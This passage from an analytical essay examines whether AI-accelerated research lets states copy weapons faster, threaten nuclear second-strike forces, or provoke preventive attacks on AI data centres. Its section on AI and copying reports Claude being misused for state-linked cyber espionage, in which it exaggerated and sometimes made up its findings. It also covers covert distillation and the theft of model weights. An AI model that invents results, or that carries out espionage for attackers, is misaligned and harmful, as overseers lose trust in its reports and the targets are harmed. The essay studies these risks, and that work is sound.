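If both sides speed up equally, the leader is ahead for the same share of the time, but each lead lasts 16 months instead of four years. A leader that produces its weapons slowly may have only a few of them before its lead ends. If the rival becomes only 1.5 times faster, it is still copying one weapon when the next arrives, so it would have to invent something itself to catch up.

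The share of time in which the leader is alone is

(L/T) × (i/c)

Here *T* is the original interval between new weapons, *L* is the rival's original delay, and AI speeds up invention *i* times and the rival's response *c* times. A result of 1 or more means the leader is always the only state with the newest weapon. In this example, that happens when *i* is at least 1.5 times *c*.

Noticing a weapon can take longer than copying it. The US Air Force kept its F-117 stealth aircraft officially secret for five years after it entered service. Suppose a rival needs four years to match a new weapon, one to notice it and three to copy it, and AI makes only the copying faster, by six times. The rival then needs a year and a half. A leader that fields a new weapon every two years is the only one to have its latest weapon 75 percent of the time, which is more than before AI. Successful spying shortens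 the leader's advantage. If the rival gets the plans a year before the weapon enters service and copies it in three years, as it would without AI, the leader has the weapon to itself for two years instead of four.

### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become too complex for latecomers to catch up cheaply by using the leader's research and avoiding its mistakes. Many scholars have assumed that latecomers can do this, and the paper agrees that they could a century ago. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

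Any two parts may interfere with each other, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to find the ones that do.

According to Gilli and Gilli, Germany matched HMS *Dreadnought* in three to five years, although it had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships. It could draw on Krupp's skill with steel and on a strong chemical industry. Gilli and Gilli argue that civilian industry helps much less today, because few civilian factories need the precision that a stealth aircraft or a quiet submarine requires.

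Gilli and Gilli's modern case is the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999, hired foreign engineers and bought foreign engines to study. It still took about 20 years to bring the J-20 into service in 2017, roughly as long as the United States took with the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 inferior, with weaker engines and a shape that radar could detect more easily. China spent about $22 billion on military aircraft engines from 2010 to 2015 without solving the engine problem.

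They also put China's saving at only 14 to 20 percent of the cost of each aircraft. The prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent, which is still modest after so much theft. For about 34 years, from the F-117's entry into service in 1983 until 2017, no rival of the United States had a stealth combat aircraft in service.

The J-20 is among the hardest weapons to copy, so it is weak evidence about simpler ones. Gilli and Gilli accept that some missiles are comparatively cheap and unsophisticated. The United States now fields a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. A rival may also not need a copy if it can find a countermeasure. In Ukraine, Russia found a way to jam the Excalibur shell within weeks or months.

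Their verdict on China may also be out of date. By most estimates, China has now built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s. The National Interest's *China's New Sixth-Generation Fighter Jet Matters* calls Chinese avionics "lagging, although comparable". A commentary in Asia Times argues that the United States still has every advantage in stealth. Neither view changes the finding that copying took decades.

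Trade can also help states overcome obstacles to copying. According to Gilli and Gilli, the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but lacked machine tools precise enough to produce them. In the early 1980s it bought such tools from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, with Norwegian controls, in breach of Western export rules. Later Soviet submarines were much quieter, though experts disagree about how much the tools contributed. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. It also points to legal barriers to copying, such as export controls, and argues that anti-proliferation treaties exist because technological barriers are not high enough.

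### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Even a complete set of plans leaves out much of what engineers know. This tacit knowledge comes from practice and spreads mainly when people work together. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They suggest that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to redo much of the work.

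An article in The Independent describes how badly the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, misjudged how much work the bomb would take. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks the physicists had underestimated.

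A state can even lose its own know-how. When the United States wanted to refurbish an old warhead, it could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank, which it had made in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost all the experts had left. Recreating the material took ten years and more than $90 million, according to Gilli and Gilli. The Americans struggled even though they had samples of the material and the original factory's few records, and did not need to spy on anyone.

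An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from public information. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. But they never had to build it, and the Manhattan Project had needed most of its people for the engineering. The two cases are compatible if tacit knowledge matters less for designing a weapon on paper than for running a factory to produce it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists among the requirements for a bomb an institution able to manage a large construction project, which a state cannot obtain by spying.

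### What spies have achieved

In the best-known case of nuclear espionage, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. Soviet leaders had their scientists copy it for the 1949 test because they knew it worked. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It did not save more time because the Soviet Union first had to build a reactor and produce enough plutonium, and documents could do little to speed that up. Soviet scientists also had a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951.

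Soviet engineers copied the B-29, America's most advanced bomber, from three that made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944. Stalin ordered an exact copy in 1945, and the Tu-4 flew less than two years later, in May 1947. Soviet factories worked in metric units and couldn't supply sheet metal in the American thicknesses, so engineers had to recalculate much of the structure. The Tu-4 entered service around 1949, about five years after the B-29 first saw combat. By 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters over Korea had shown how vulnerable such bombers had become, so the American lead had lasted for most of the B-29's useful life.

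Modern spies steal far more data than earlier spies did but gain less from it. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring with hackers in China to steal military aircraft data. The hackers claimed to have taken about 630,000 files on the C-17 transport aircraft. China's Y-20, which looks similar, entered service in 2016, more than 20 years after the C-17. China had begun work on the Y-20 before the theft, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the files saved.

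These cases fit Gilli and Gilli's argument that copying has become slower. They also show that good information helps most when the copier already has capable factories and engineers. The Soviet Union had both in 1945, although its aircraft industry was behind America's. China has far more experience with modern fighters now than when it began the J-20. A thief with stronger industry may therefore get more from the next stolen design, even without AI.

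### What AI could do for a copier

AI could certainly help with reading. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each of the 630,000 files on the C-17 would need 105,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work. An AI system could sort the files within days and pass the most useful ones to specialists.

Hackers already use AI for spying. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to target about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting data and sorting it by value, and the human operator then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

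Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, however, and the targets it lists are technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, not weapons makers. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so people had to check everything. For a weapons engineer, an invented measurement could be worse than a missing one, because the engineer might not discover the mistake until a test failed.

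Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case more closely related to weapons, in which a group that the company links to Russian intelligence used AI throughout a spying campaign against Ukraine and its supporters. The group stole the development software for a drone's vision system and reverse-engineered it in several days. It learned how the system was built, which parts it used, who supplied them and what the maker planned to release next. Information like this can let a state know about a new product before it is announced, rather than some time after. Anthropic does not say whether anyone in Russia then built a copy.

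Open sources can also shorten the time a state takes to notice a rival's new weapon. Anthropic describes a three-person team in China that used Claude to study an American-style microwave weapon for use against drone swarms, only days after the weapon was publicly disclosed. The team tried to identify a key component and its supplier in order to copy the weapon and find countermeasures. It wrote briefings for senior officials, but Anthropic gives no sign that the team succeeded.

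It is harder to judge whether AI can replace missing know-how. In the weapons cases Anthropic found, people used Claude to write software for equipment they already had and understood. A group in northern Yemen used it instead of software engineers to work on a guided rocket. Their field test appears to have failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. AI may have made their next attempt quicker, but it did not prevent the failure. Anthropic banned the accounts and has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

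Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could complement human intuition but not replace it. Today's models are far more capable, so that judgement needs fresh evidence. A model can do some of what an experienced colleague does, such as suggesting why a part cracked or listing twenty ways to make it, but it can't have read know-how that nobody wrote down. If it helps a team work through those twenty ways faster, the team may develop this tacit knowledge sooner, without having to steal it.

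AI could also lead people to write down more tacit knowledge, which spies could then steal. Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, wrote with colleagues that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". Engineers who work with an AI assistant write down a great deal, including their questions, failed ideas and reasons for choosing one design over another. If AI also organises old nuclear weapons records, as American officials want, it could help prevent another loss of knowledge like Fogbank, but those records would be more useful to a hacker than finished drawings.

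At the same time, faster design makes stolen drawings less valuable. Suppose that, in the hypothetical ten-year programme, a thief with the plans needs one year for design instead of three, three years for testing instead of four, and the usual three for production. The thief finishes in seven years instead of ten, so theft saves three years. If AI makes design ten times faster for everyone, the inventor needs 7.3 years and the thief 6.1, so theft saves only 1.2 years. Most of that saving comes from testing. Spies would then have more reason to go after test results and production methods.

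### Stealing the AI itself

A rival could also steal the AI model that speeds up the inventor's work. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that its developer sets during training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission or most of its safeguards. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but its weights fit on a few storage drives, and copying them doesn't require a complicated factory, as copying a jet engine does.

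CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* calls unreleased model weights high-value targets, especially for states with less computing power than the United States. It reports FBI officials' warnings that China and others are targeting American AI companies, and says OpenAI has reported break-ins aimed at details of its models. It does not describe a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. A model that a weapons laboratory had trained further on secret data would be an even more valuable target, because it might also contain some of the laboratory's experience.

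Such a theft could also provoke a crisis. CSIS warns that when AI companies and nuclear laboratories share systems, a government might mistake a rival's attempt to steal commercial AI for spying on its nuclear forces. It might then retaliate much more strongly than it would against an ordinary theft, which could lead to a nuclear confrontation.

Rivals can gain much of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Distillation is common and legitimate, but Anthropic accuses seven AI developers in China of doing it covertly, through fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that a US intelligence advisory has named six Chinese firms and that Beijing rejects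 the claims. Anthropic competes with these firms, and it has not shown how much of their progress came from copying. It saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, so restricting access to a model may delay this kind of copying.

In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A year earlier it had put the gap at roughly a year. Both estimates rest on general tests rather than tests of weapons engineering, and they leave out models that companies use internally before release. A weapons laboratory with early access to such models could therefore be further ahead than the estimates suggest.

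A gap of months in AI matters little if copying takes years. Suppose a rival would need four years to copy a weapon without AI, and AI that triples its speed arrives half a year after the leader gets it. The rival does half a year's work at the old pace and the remaining three and a half years' work in 14 months. Copying therefore takes 20 months, compared with 16 if the AI had arrived without delay. This assumes that the rival can use its AI as well as the leader does, which also depends on its computers and engineers.

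Open-weight models also make copying harder to monitor. A company can ban an account, but it cannot see what a state does with a model running on the state's own computers. Anthropic reports that one Chinese researcher ran such a model alongside Claude while developing software to plan attacks on air defences. Companies will therefore tend to detect careless users and miss the well-equipped state laboratories that matter most to the balance of power.

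### The missing comparison

Nobody has published a measurement of how much AI shortens the time needed to copy a weapon. In the known cases, people tried to copy or spy with AI, but there is no record of how long the same work would have taken without it, and few cases show the results. The COW data on when states adopted new arms technologies could provide a baseline from before current AI models, although an adoption date does not show whether a state copied a weapon, bought it or invented it independently.

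Researchers could test the design stage with harmless equipment. Some engineers would design a water pump from a list of requirements, while others would reproduce an existing pump from incomplete documents. Half of each group would use AI. If AI cut the inventors' time from 12 weeks to four and the copiers' from eight to four, invention would be three times as fast and copying twice as fast. The speedup for invention would then be 1.5 times the speedup for copying, the ratio at which the rival in the earlier example stops catching up. Both groups should also build and test their pumps because, judging by the J-20 and Fogbank, copiers lose most of their time after they have the plans.

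## Could faster research make nuclear forces vulnerable?

A technological lead of a year or two rarely gives a country enough time to re-equip its army. But it could be long enough for a disarming first strike, an attack that destroys a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can fire them, because the attacker would need its advantage only once. If faster research made such a strike possible, it would remove the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other.

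To disarm a nuclear-armed state, an attacker would have to find nearly every missile submarine, mobile launcher and silo, destroy them almost at once, and stop any surviving weapons from reaching its own cities. It could not rehearse this against the real targets, because a rehearsal would look like the start of an attack.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

If a rival had 100 nuclear weapons, each in a different place, and an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, one weapon would survive on average. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that none survived would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent, so the attacker would probably still suffer a nuclear strike.

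| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

The results of real attacks would be linked, because one successful deception could spoil many attacks together. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker's sensors work as intended, in which case the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each weapon. In the other 10 percent of cases, the rival has fooled the sensors and the chance of destroying each weapon falls to 90.9 percent. The average is still 99 percent. The chance that no weapon survives rises to about 81 percent, but if the deception works, about nine weapons survive instead of one. The attacker would not know in advance whether its sensors had been fooled.

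Submarines make a disarming strike harder because each one carries many weapons. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025 with Nikita Lalwani, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of sinking each, one would escape on average, and the chance of sinking all ten would be 35 percent.

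### Could AI make the oceans transparent?

Pruet and colleagues imagine a century of progress in undersea sensing between 2030 and 2040. The US Navy intends its Columbia-class submarines to serve into the 2080s, so sensing in 2040 would be about fifty years ahead of what the navy's planners expected the submarines to face at the end of their lives. Baird Maritime's *Nuclear-armed submarines and US defence strategy* calls it a "longevity-acceleration paradox" that the navy is buying a few very expensive, hard-to-modify vessels while most other technology favours cheap systems that manufacturers can replace quickly.

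The example draws on real research. Engineers have long tried to use AI to pick out a submarine's faint magnetic trace and to combine signals from different kinds of sensor. Generative AI also shows some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. Pruet and colleagues say nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

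Better submarine detectors would still face physical limits. Seawater blocks nearly all radar, so navies mainly listen for sound, which the ocean distorts and which shipping and waves can drown out. Magnetic detectors avoid this noise, but the magnetic field of a distant object weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector has to be a thousand times as sensitive to reach ten times as far. A century of progress in sensitivity might therefore increase the range much less than it increases the sensitivity.

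American missile submarines also have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025). If each sensor could detect a submarine up to 10 kilometres away, covering 30 million square kilometres would take about 95,000 sensors. Doubling the range would cut this to about 24,000. The state deploying the sensors would still have to build and power them, collect their signals and protect them from sabotage, and rivals would probably notice.

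AI could help most by finding weak signals in large amounts of data, but a more sensitive search also produces more false alarms. If software checked a million patches of ocean each day for ten submarines and wrongly flagged one patch in a thousand, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. Even if it found all ten submarines, only about one alarm in 100 would be real. Better software would lower the error rate, but a rival could raise it again with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

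So far, submarines seem to be staying ahead of the technology used to find them. Stefanick finds that the distance at which navies can detect submarines by listening appears to be shrinking, despite better sonar and signal processing, because submarines have become quieter. Nuclear submarines occasionally collide because neither crew has detected the other. Navies therefore rely more on active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, and submarine builders respond with coatings that absorb the pulse.

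Stefanick expects the protection of missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them, and judges that they will remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. His main reason is that Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended waters near home, such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where they can install and repair sensors more easily than a distant enemy can. New sensors would help them detect American attack submarines sent to hunt there. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, but only 50 in its whole navy in 2022.

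Twenty years is less than half the planned life of a Columbia-class submarine. If AI made undersea science advance ten times faster, twenty years of progress at the old pace would take only two. Stefanick's conclusion could still hold if AI sped up quieting and decoys as much as detection, but the two sides may not benefit equally. A navy can change patrol areas or deploy new decoys fairly quickly, yet it can't easily replace the hull and machinery of a submarine it has already built, while its rival can keep improving its detection software.

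Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Cote (2019), who studies submarine warfare, writes that undersea geography is to some degree "destiny". Winter-Levy cites research by Green and Long suggesting that the Soviet navy was slow to adapt, but he says the American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike. A country can therefore threaten a rival's submarines for years without being able to destroy its whole nuclear force.

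### Launchers and silos

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which crews can hide under bridges or netting and move at night. AI seems better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Software trained on pictures of the launchers could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb.

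The area where a mobile launcher could be grows with the square of the time since anyone last saw it. If faster analysis halves that time, the launcher can travel only half as far, and the area shrinks to a quarter. But if the launcher drives twice as fast, the area returns to its original size. The defender can also build fake launchers or cover roads with netting, and none of these measures requires advanced AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that an attacker would have to send each launcher's position to its weapons, and that the launcher could move again before the weapons arrived.

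Silos are easy to find, but they are hard to destroy because they are underground and heavily reinforced. Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing have made nuclear arsenals increasingly vulnerable. They also warn that arms control has added to the danger, because negotiated cuts left an attacker with fewer targets as weapons improved. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon had a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. If the rival had cut its force to 20, the chance of destroying all 20 would be 82 percent.

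The trends that worry Lieber and Press were well under way before current AI models, so AI would add to an existing problem. Their argument is strongest for states with few weapons, or with weapons concentrated in silos and ports, and weaker for states that keep several submarines at sea.

### Missile defence

An attacker could tolerate a few surviving missiles if it could shoot them down. If ten warheads survived a first strike and a defence system stopped each with 90 percent probability, there would be a 35 percent chance that none got through. The same system would let through about 100 of 1,000 warheads. A rival may therefore fear a missile defence that would be nearly useless against its full force, because it might stop the few warheads left after a first strike.

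Even the easier task of shooting down missiles is very hard. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China would arrive in less than 30 minutes, and they can release decoys that cost much less than the interceptors sent against them. AI could help predict the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys and find materials for lighter interceptors. But software needs good data to learn to recognise decoys, and a rival can hide its decoys or mislead observers during its tests. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one.

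A state can also deliver nuclear weapons by routes that the defence does not cover. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that American missile defence appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. A breakthrough in defence might therefore leave the defended state less safe than it expected and expose everyone to more unusual weapons.

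### Would mutual deterrence survive?

Under "mutual assured destruction", each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Lieber and Press warned in 2006 that this situation was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that they repeated the warning in 2023. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could end it. A successful first strike might begin and finish a war between great powers within hours.

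Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not enable any state to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, at least if progress is gradual. AI may help with each part of the attack, but the attacker has to succeed at every part at once while the rival tries to mislead it. Lalwani asks whether a US president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Destroying the rival's command posts would not reliably prevent retaliation either. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order them to retaliate if the government has been destroyed.

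Fearon reaches a similar conclusion even for AI far beyond human ability. He doubts that any AI could reliably estimate an attack's chance of success, because the attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, many involving hardware, that nobody could test together. The defender could also respond in many ways. One idea, which he credits to Andrew Lim, is that the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if submarines ever became easy to find in the oceans.

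Fearon gives good reasons for a cautious leader to distrust a plan for a first strike, but an overconfident leader might trust it anyway. His argument concerns states with "well-postured" forces, meaning forces arranged so that enough of them would survive a first strike. A country with a small arsenal in a few known places has much less protection. The countermeasures would also take time and might not be ready when a state needed them.

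AI may help the side hiding nuclear forces as much as the side searching for them. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, expects AI to improve military deception, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. He also argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be too complex for any computer. Winter-Levy is unsure whether to accept that argument. The claim about deception is easier to accept because the history of submarines and decoys supports it.

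The disagreement depends heavily on how fast AI improves compared with how fast rivals adapt. Suppose a rival needs one year to notice a new threat and four more to build countermeasures. If the attacker needs six years to lay a network of undersea sensors, the countermeasures are ready a year before the network is. If the attacker instead spends six months improving the software that analyses its existing intelligence, the rival is exposed for four and a half years. The rival may never notice the improvement, because it doesn't require installing sensors that the rival could detect.

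Faster research could therefore be most dangerous where it requires the least new hardware. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could leave nuclear forces temporarily vulnerable, though they expect military testing and political caution to delay any attempt to exploit this. Horowitz says the risk to second-strike forces would grow if AI, batteries, communications and other relevant technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. He sees plausible arguments on both sides and too little evidence to settle the matter.

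Strategists also disagree about how close to perfect a strike would have to be to be useful. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. By that reasoning, it would matter little if the share a strike could destroy rose from 80 to 95 percent. US policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that is right, the same improvement could make American threats more credible and give Russia or China a reason to respond, even if no president would ever consider a first strike.

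In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of an AI race will not be able to dominate the world if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact. If AI threatens deterrence, they argue, other countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, which will endanger the winner too.

### What a frightened state might do

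Karl Mueller, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. Faster research could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a first strike feasible. If a government expects to lose its deterrent, most of the ways it could respond are risky.

A state that fears its nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable could build more weapons. If an attacker can destroy each weapon with 90 percent probability, the state needs 100 weapons for ten to survive on average. If research raises that probability to 99 percent, it needs 1,000 for the same number to survive. Decoys and better hiding places would usually be cheaper, but a government that doubts whether these will work may want the extra weapons as well. Its rival would see a tenfold increase and might conclude that the state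 was preparing to attack.

A state could also adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing its missiles as soon as satellites or radars report an incoming attack. Its missiles would no longer need to survive an attack, but a false alarm could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. If a launch-on-warning policy carried a 1 percent risk of accidental war each year, the risk over 20 years would be about 18 percent.

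A government that feared losing contact with its forces might allow local commanders to launch without further orders. This makes retaliation more certain, but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake. Even precautions that seem modest carry risks. Winter-Levy notes that mobile launchers that drive faster are more likely to have accidents, and that forces that communicate less to avoid detection are harder to control.

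These dangers would be greatest in a crisis. Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to launch a planned first strike in peacetime just because the odds have improved. He worries more about a confrontation in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A state that already doubted its deterrent would have less reason to wait, and if it had also adopted launch on warning, a false alarm could lead it to launch.

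Horowitz argues that states that trust their second-strike forces have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to take those risks than the United States. If he is right, a state could sometimes make itself safer by helping a rival feel secure than by developing a better way to find the rival's submarines.

### Is any state responding to AI in this way?

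No government is publicly known to have enlarged its arsenal, adopted launch on warning or delegated launch authority because of AI. The nearest example is China, which has rapidly expanded its nuclear forces. In testimony reproduced by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), the head of US Strategic Command said he had formally declared a Chinese "strategic breakout" in September 2021. China had also tested a missile that flew partly around the Earth and released a glide vehicle. Such a route could help the weapon avoid missile defences. By 2020, the Pentagon had reported that China was moving towards launch on warning.

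All of this began before the current generation of AI models. The testimony calls China's intentions "opaque", and American missile defence, more accurate conventional weapons and China's growing ambitions are all plausible reasons for its actions. Russia's work on Poseidon also has an older explanation. These cases show how states may respond when they doubt their deterrent, but they are not evidence of a response to AI.

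American officials express confidence in their submarines. Vice Admiral Johnny Wolfe told a Senate subcommittee that they were survivable and could carry out a second strike, the War Department reported. He runs the navy's missile programmes and was speaking publicly about a deterrent, so he was very unlikely to express doubt. The continued construction of Columbia-class submarines is better evidence, since the United States would probably not spend so much on them if it expected rivals to find them.

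It may be hard to tell whether a state is changing its nuclear forces in response to AI. China would build the same silos whether it feared AI-assisted tracking or American missile defence, and it need not explain why. An official document that named AI as the cause would be strong evidence. So would a sudden change in where missile submarines patrol, if it followed a known advance in detection. Outsiders might not learn of either until years later.

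## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI advance?

A state that fears for its nuclear forces could also hack the computers behind a rival's AI, cut off their electricity or bomb the data centres. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it was already at war with the United States and was not trying to stop a research project. No state is publicly known to have used force to slow a rival's progress in AI, so the evidence comes from theory, game models, exercises and past attacks on nuclear programmes.

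### What would leaders have to believe?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states would go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it really did transform the balance of power. The two RAND researchers examined three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Clark, in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables on which they think the risk depends:

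- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- what it would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that an attack is less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a trailing state may then think it has time to catch up.

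An attack's success depends partly on how concentrated the rival's AI infrastructure is. If AGI requires a few enormous data centres, an attacker could hope to delay it by destroying them. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. A state that expects war or ruinous demands anyway also has less to lose by attacking first.

An invented example shows how these variables work together. Two states share something that yields one unit of benefit a year, and each gets half. One is about to acquire an AI that will permanently cut the other's share. The threatened state can delay the AI by attacking, but the attack may start a war that leaves it with nothing. If *W* is what it gets by never attacking and *G* is what the delay is worth, it should attack only if the chance of war is below

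G/(G + W)

As in the bargaining model, a benefit next year is worth 95 percent of the same benefit today. If the state's share is about to fall from 50 to 10 percent, *W* is 0.1 × 20 = 2. Delaying the fall by one year saves 0.4, so the limit is 0.4/2.4, or 17 percent.

| Length of the delay | Highest acceptable risk of war if the share falls from 50 to 10 percent | If it falls from 50 to 40 percent |
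|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17% | 1% |
| 5 years | 48% | 5% |
| Permanent | 80% | 20% |

A state that expects to lose nearly everything might risk war even for a short delay, while one that expects a modest loss would attack only if the risk of war were very low. The example assumes that the attack is certain to cause the delay and that a state would lose only the disputed benefits in a war. A nuclear war would destroy far more, so the risk a state would accept is lower than in the example.

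Burdette and Demelash see the greatest danger when leaders believe both that AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them and that they can prevent this by force without starting a general war. Few governments are likely to believe both, which helps explain the low overall estimate. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers to preventive attacks instead of preventive war, which allows for a raid that does not lead to a wider war.

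They also think a state is more likely to attack to keep an existing monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI first. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what it can do and may expect it to help against retaliation, while a state without it has to rely on a forecast. But the United States had a similar monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack to keep it.

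RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Clark points out that advisers who convince leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may help them prepare, but may also make them more willing to attack.

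### Gradual and abrupt gains

Pruet and colleagues use a scenario with two countries to show why the pace of AI matters. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

If AI improves gradually as countries put more resources into it, the trailing state has little reason to attack, because attacking would leave it worse off and the consequences of waiting would be tolerable. If AI instead brings a sudden, decisive advantage, the trailing state may expect waiting to harm it more than a war would. In both cases the leader wants to keep its lead, because AI also has economic benefits.

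"Spiky" AI falls between these extremes and is extraordinary in only a few narrow areas, such as hacking. The trailing state would suddenly be at a disadvantage in one kind of conflict but might still be safe in others. An AI that excelled only at finding submarines would alarm a nuclear power much more than one that excelled only at designing trucks.

Even steady growth in computing can lead to abrupt military gains that outsiders may not anticipate. Pruet and colleagues give the example of AI that plans military operations several decisions ahead. If an enemy's trap becomes visible only six decisions ahead, a planner that looks five ahead will walk into it, but could avoid it by looking just one more decision ahead.

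In a publication by Kreps and colleagues, the contributors disagree about whether a faster AI race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so she thinks a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety. He also warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but a state racing for military advantage has strong reasons to hide its progress.

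### Mutual assured AI malfunction

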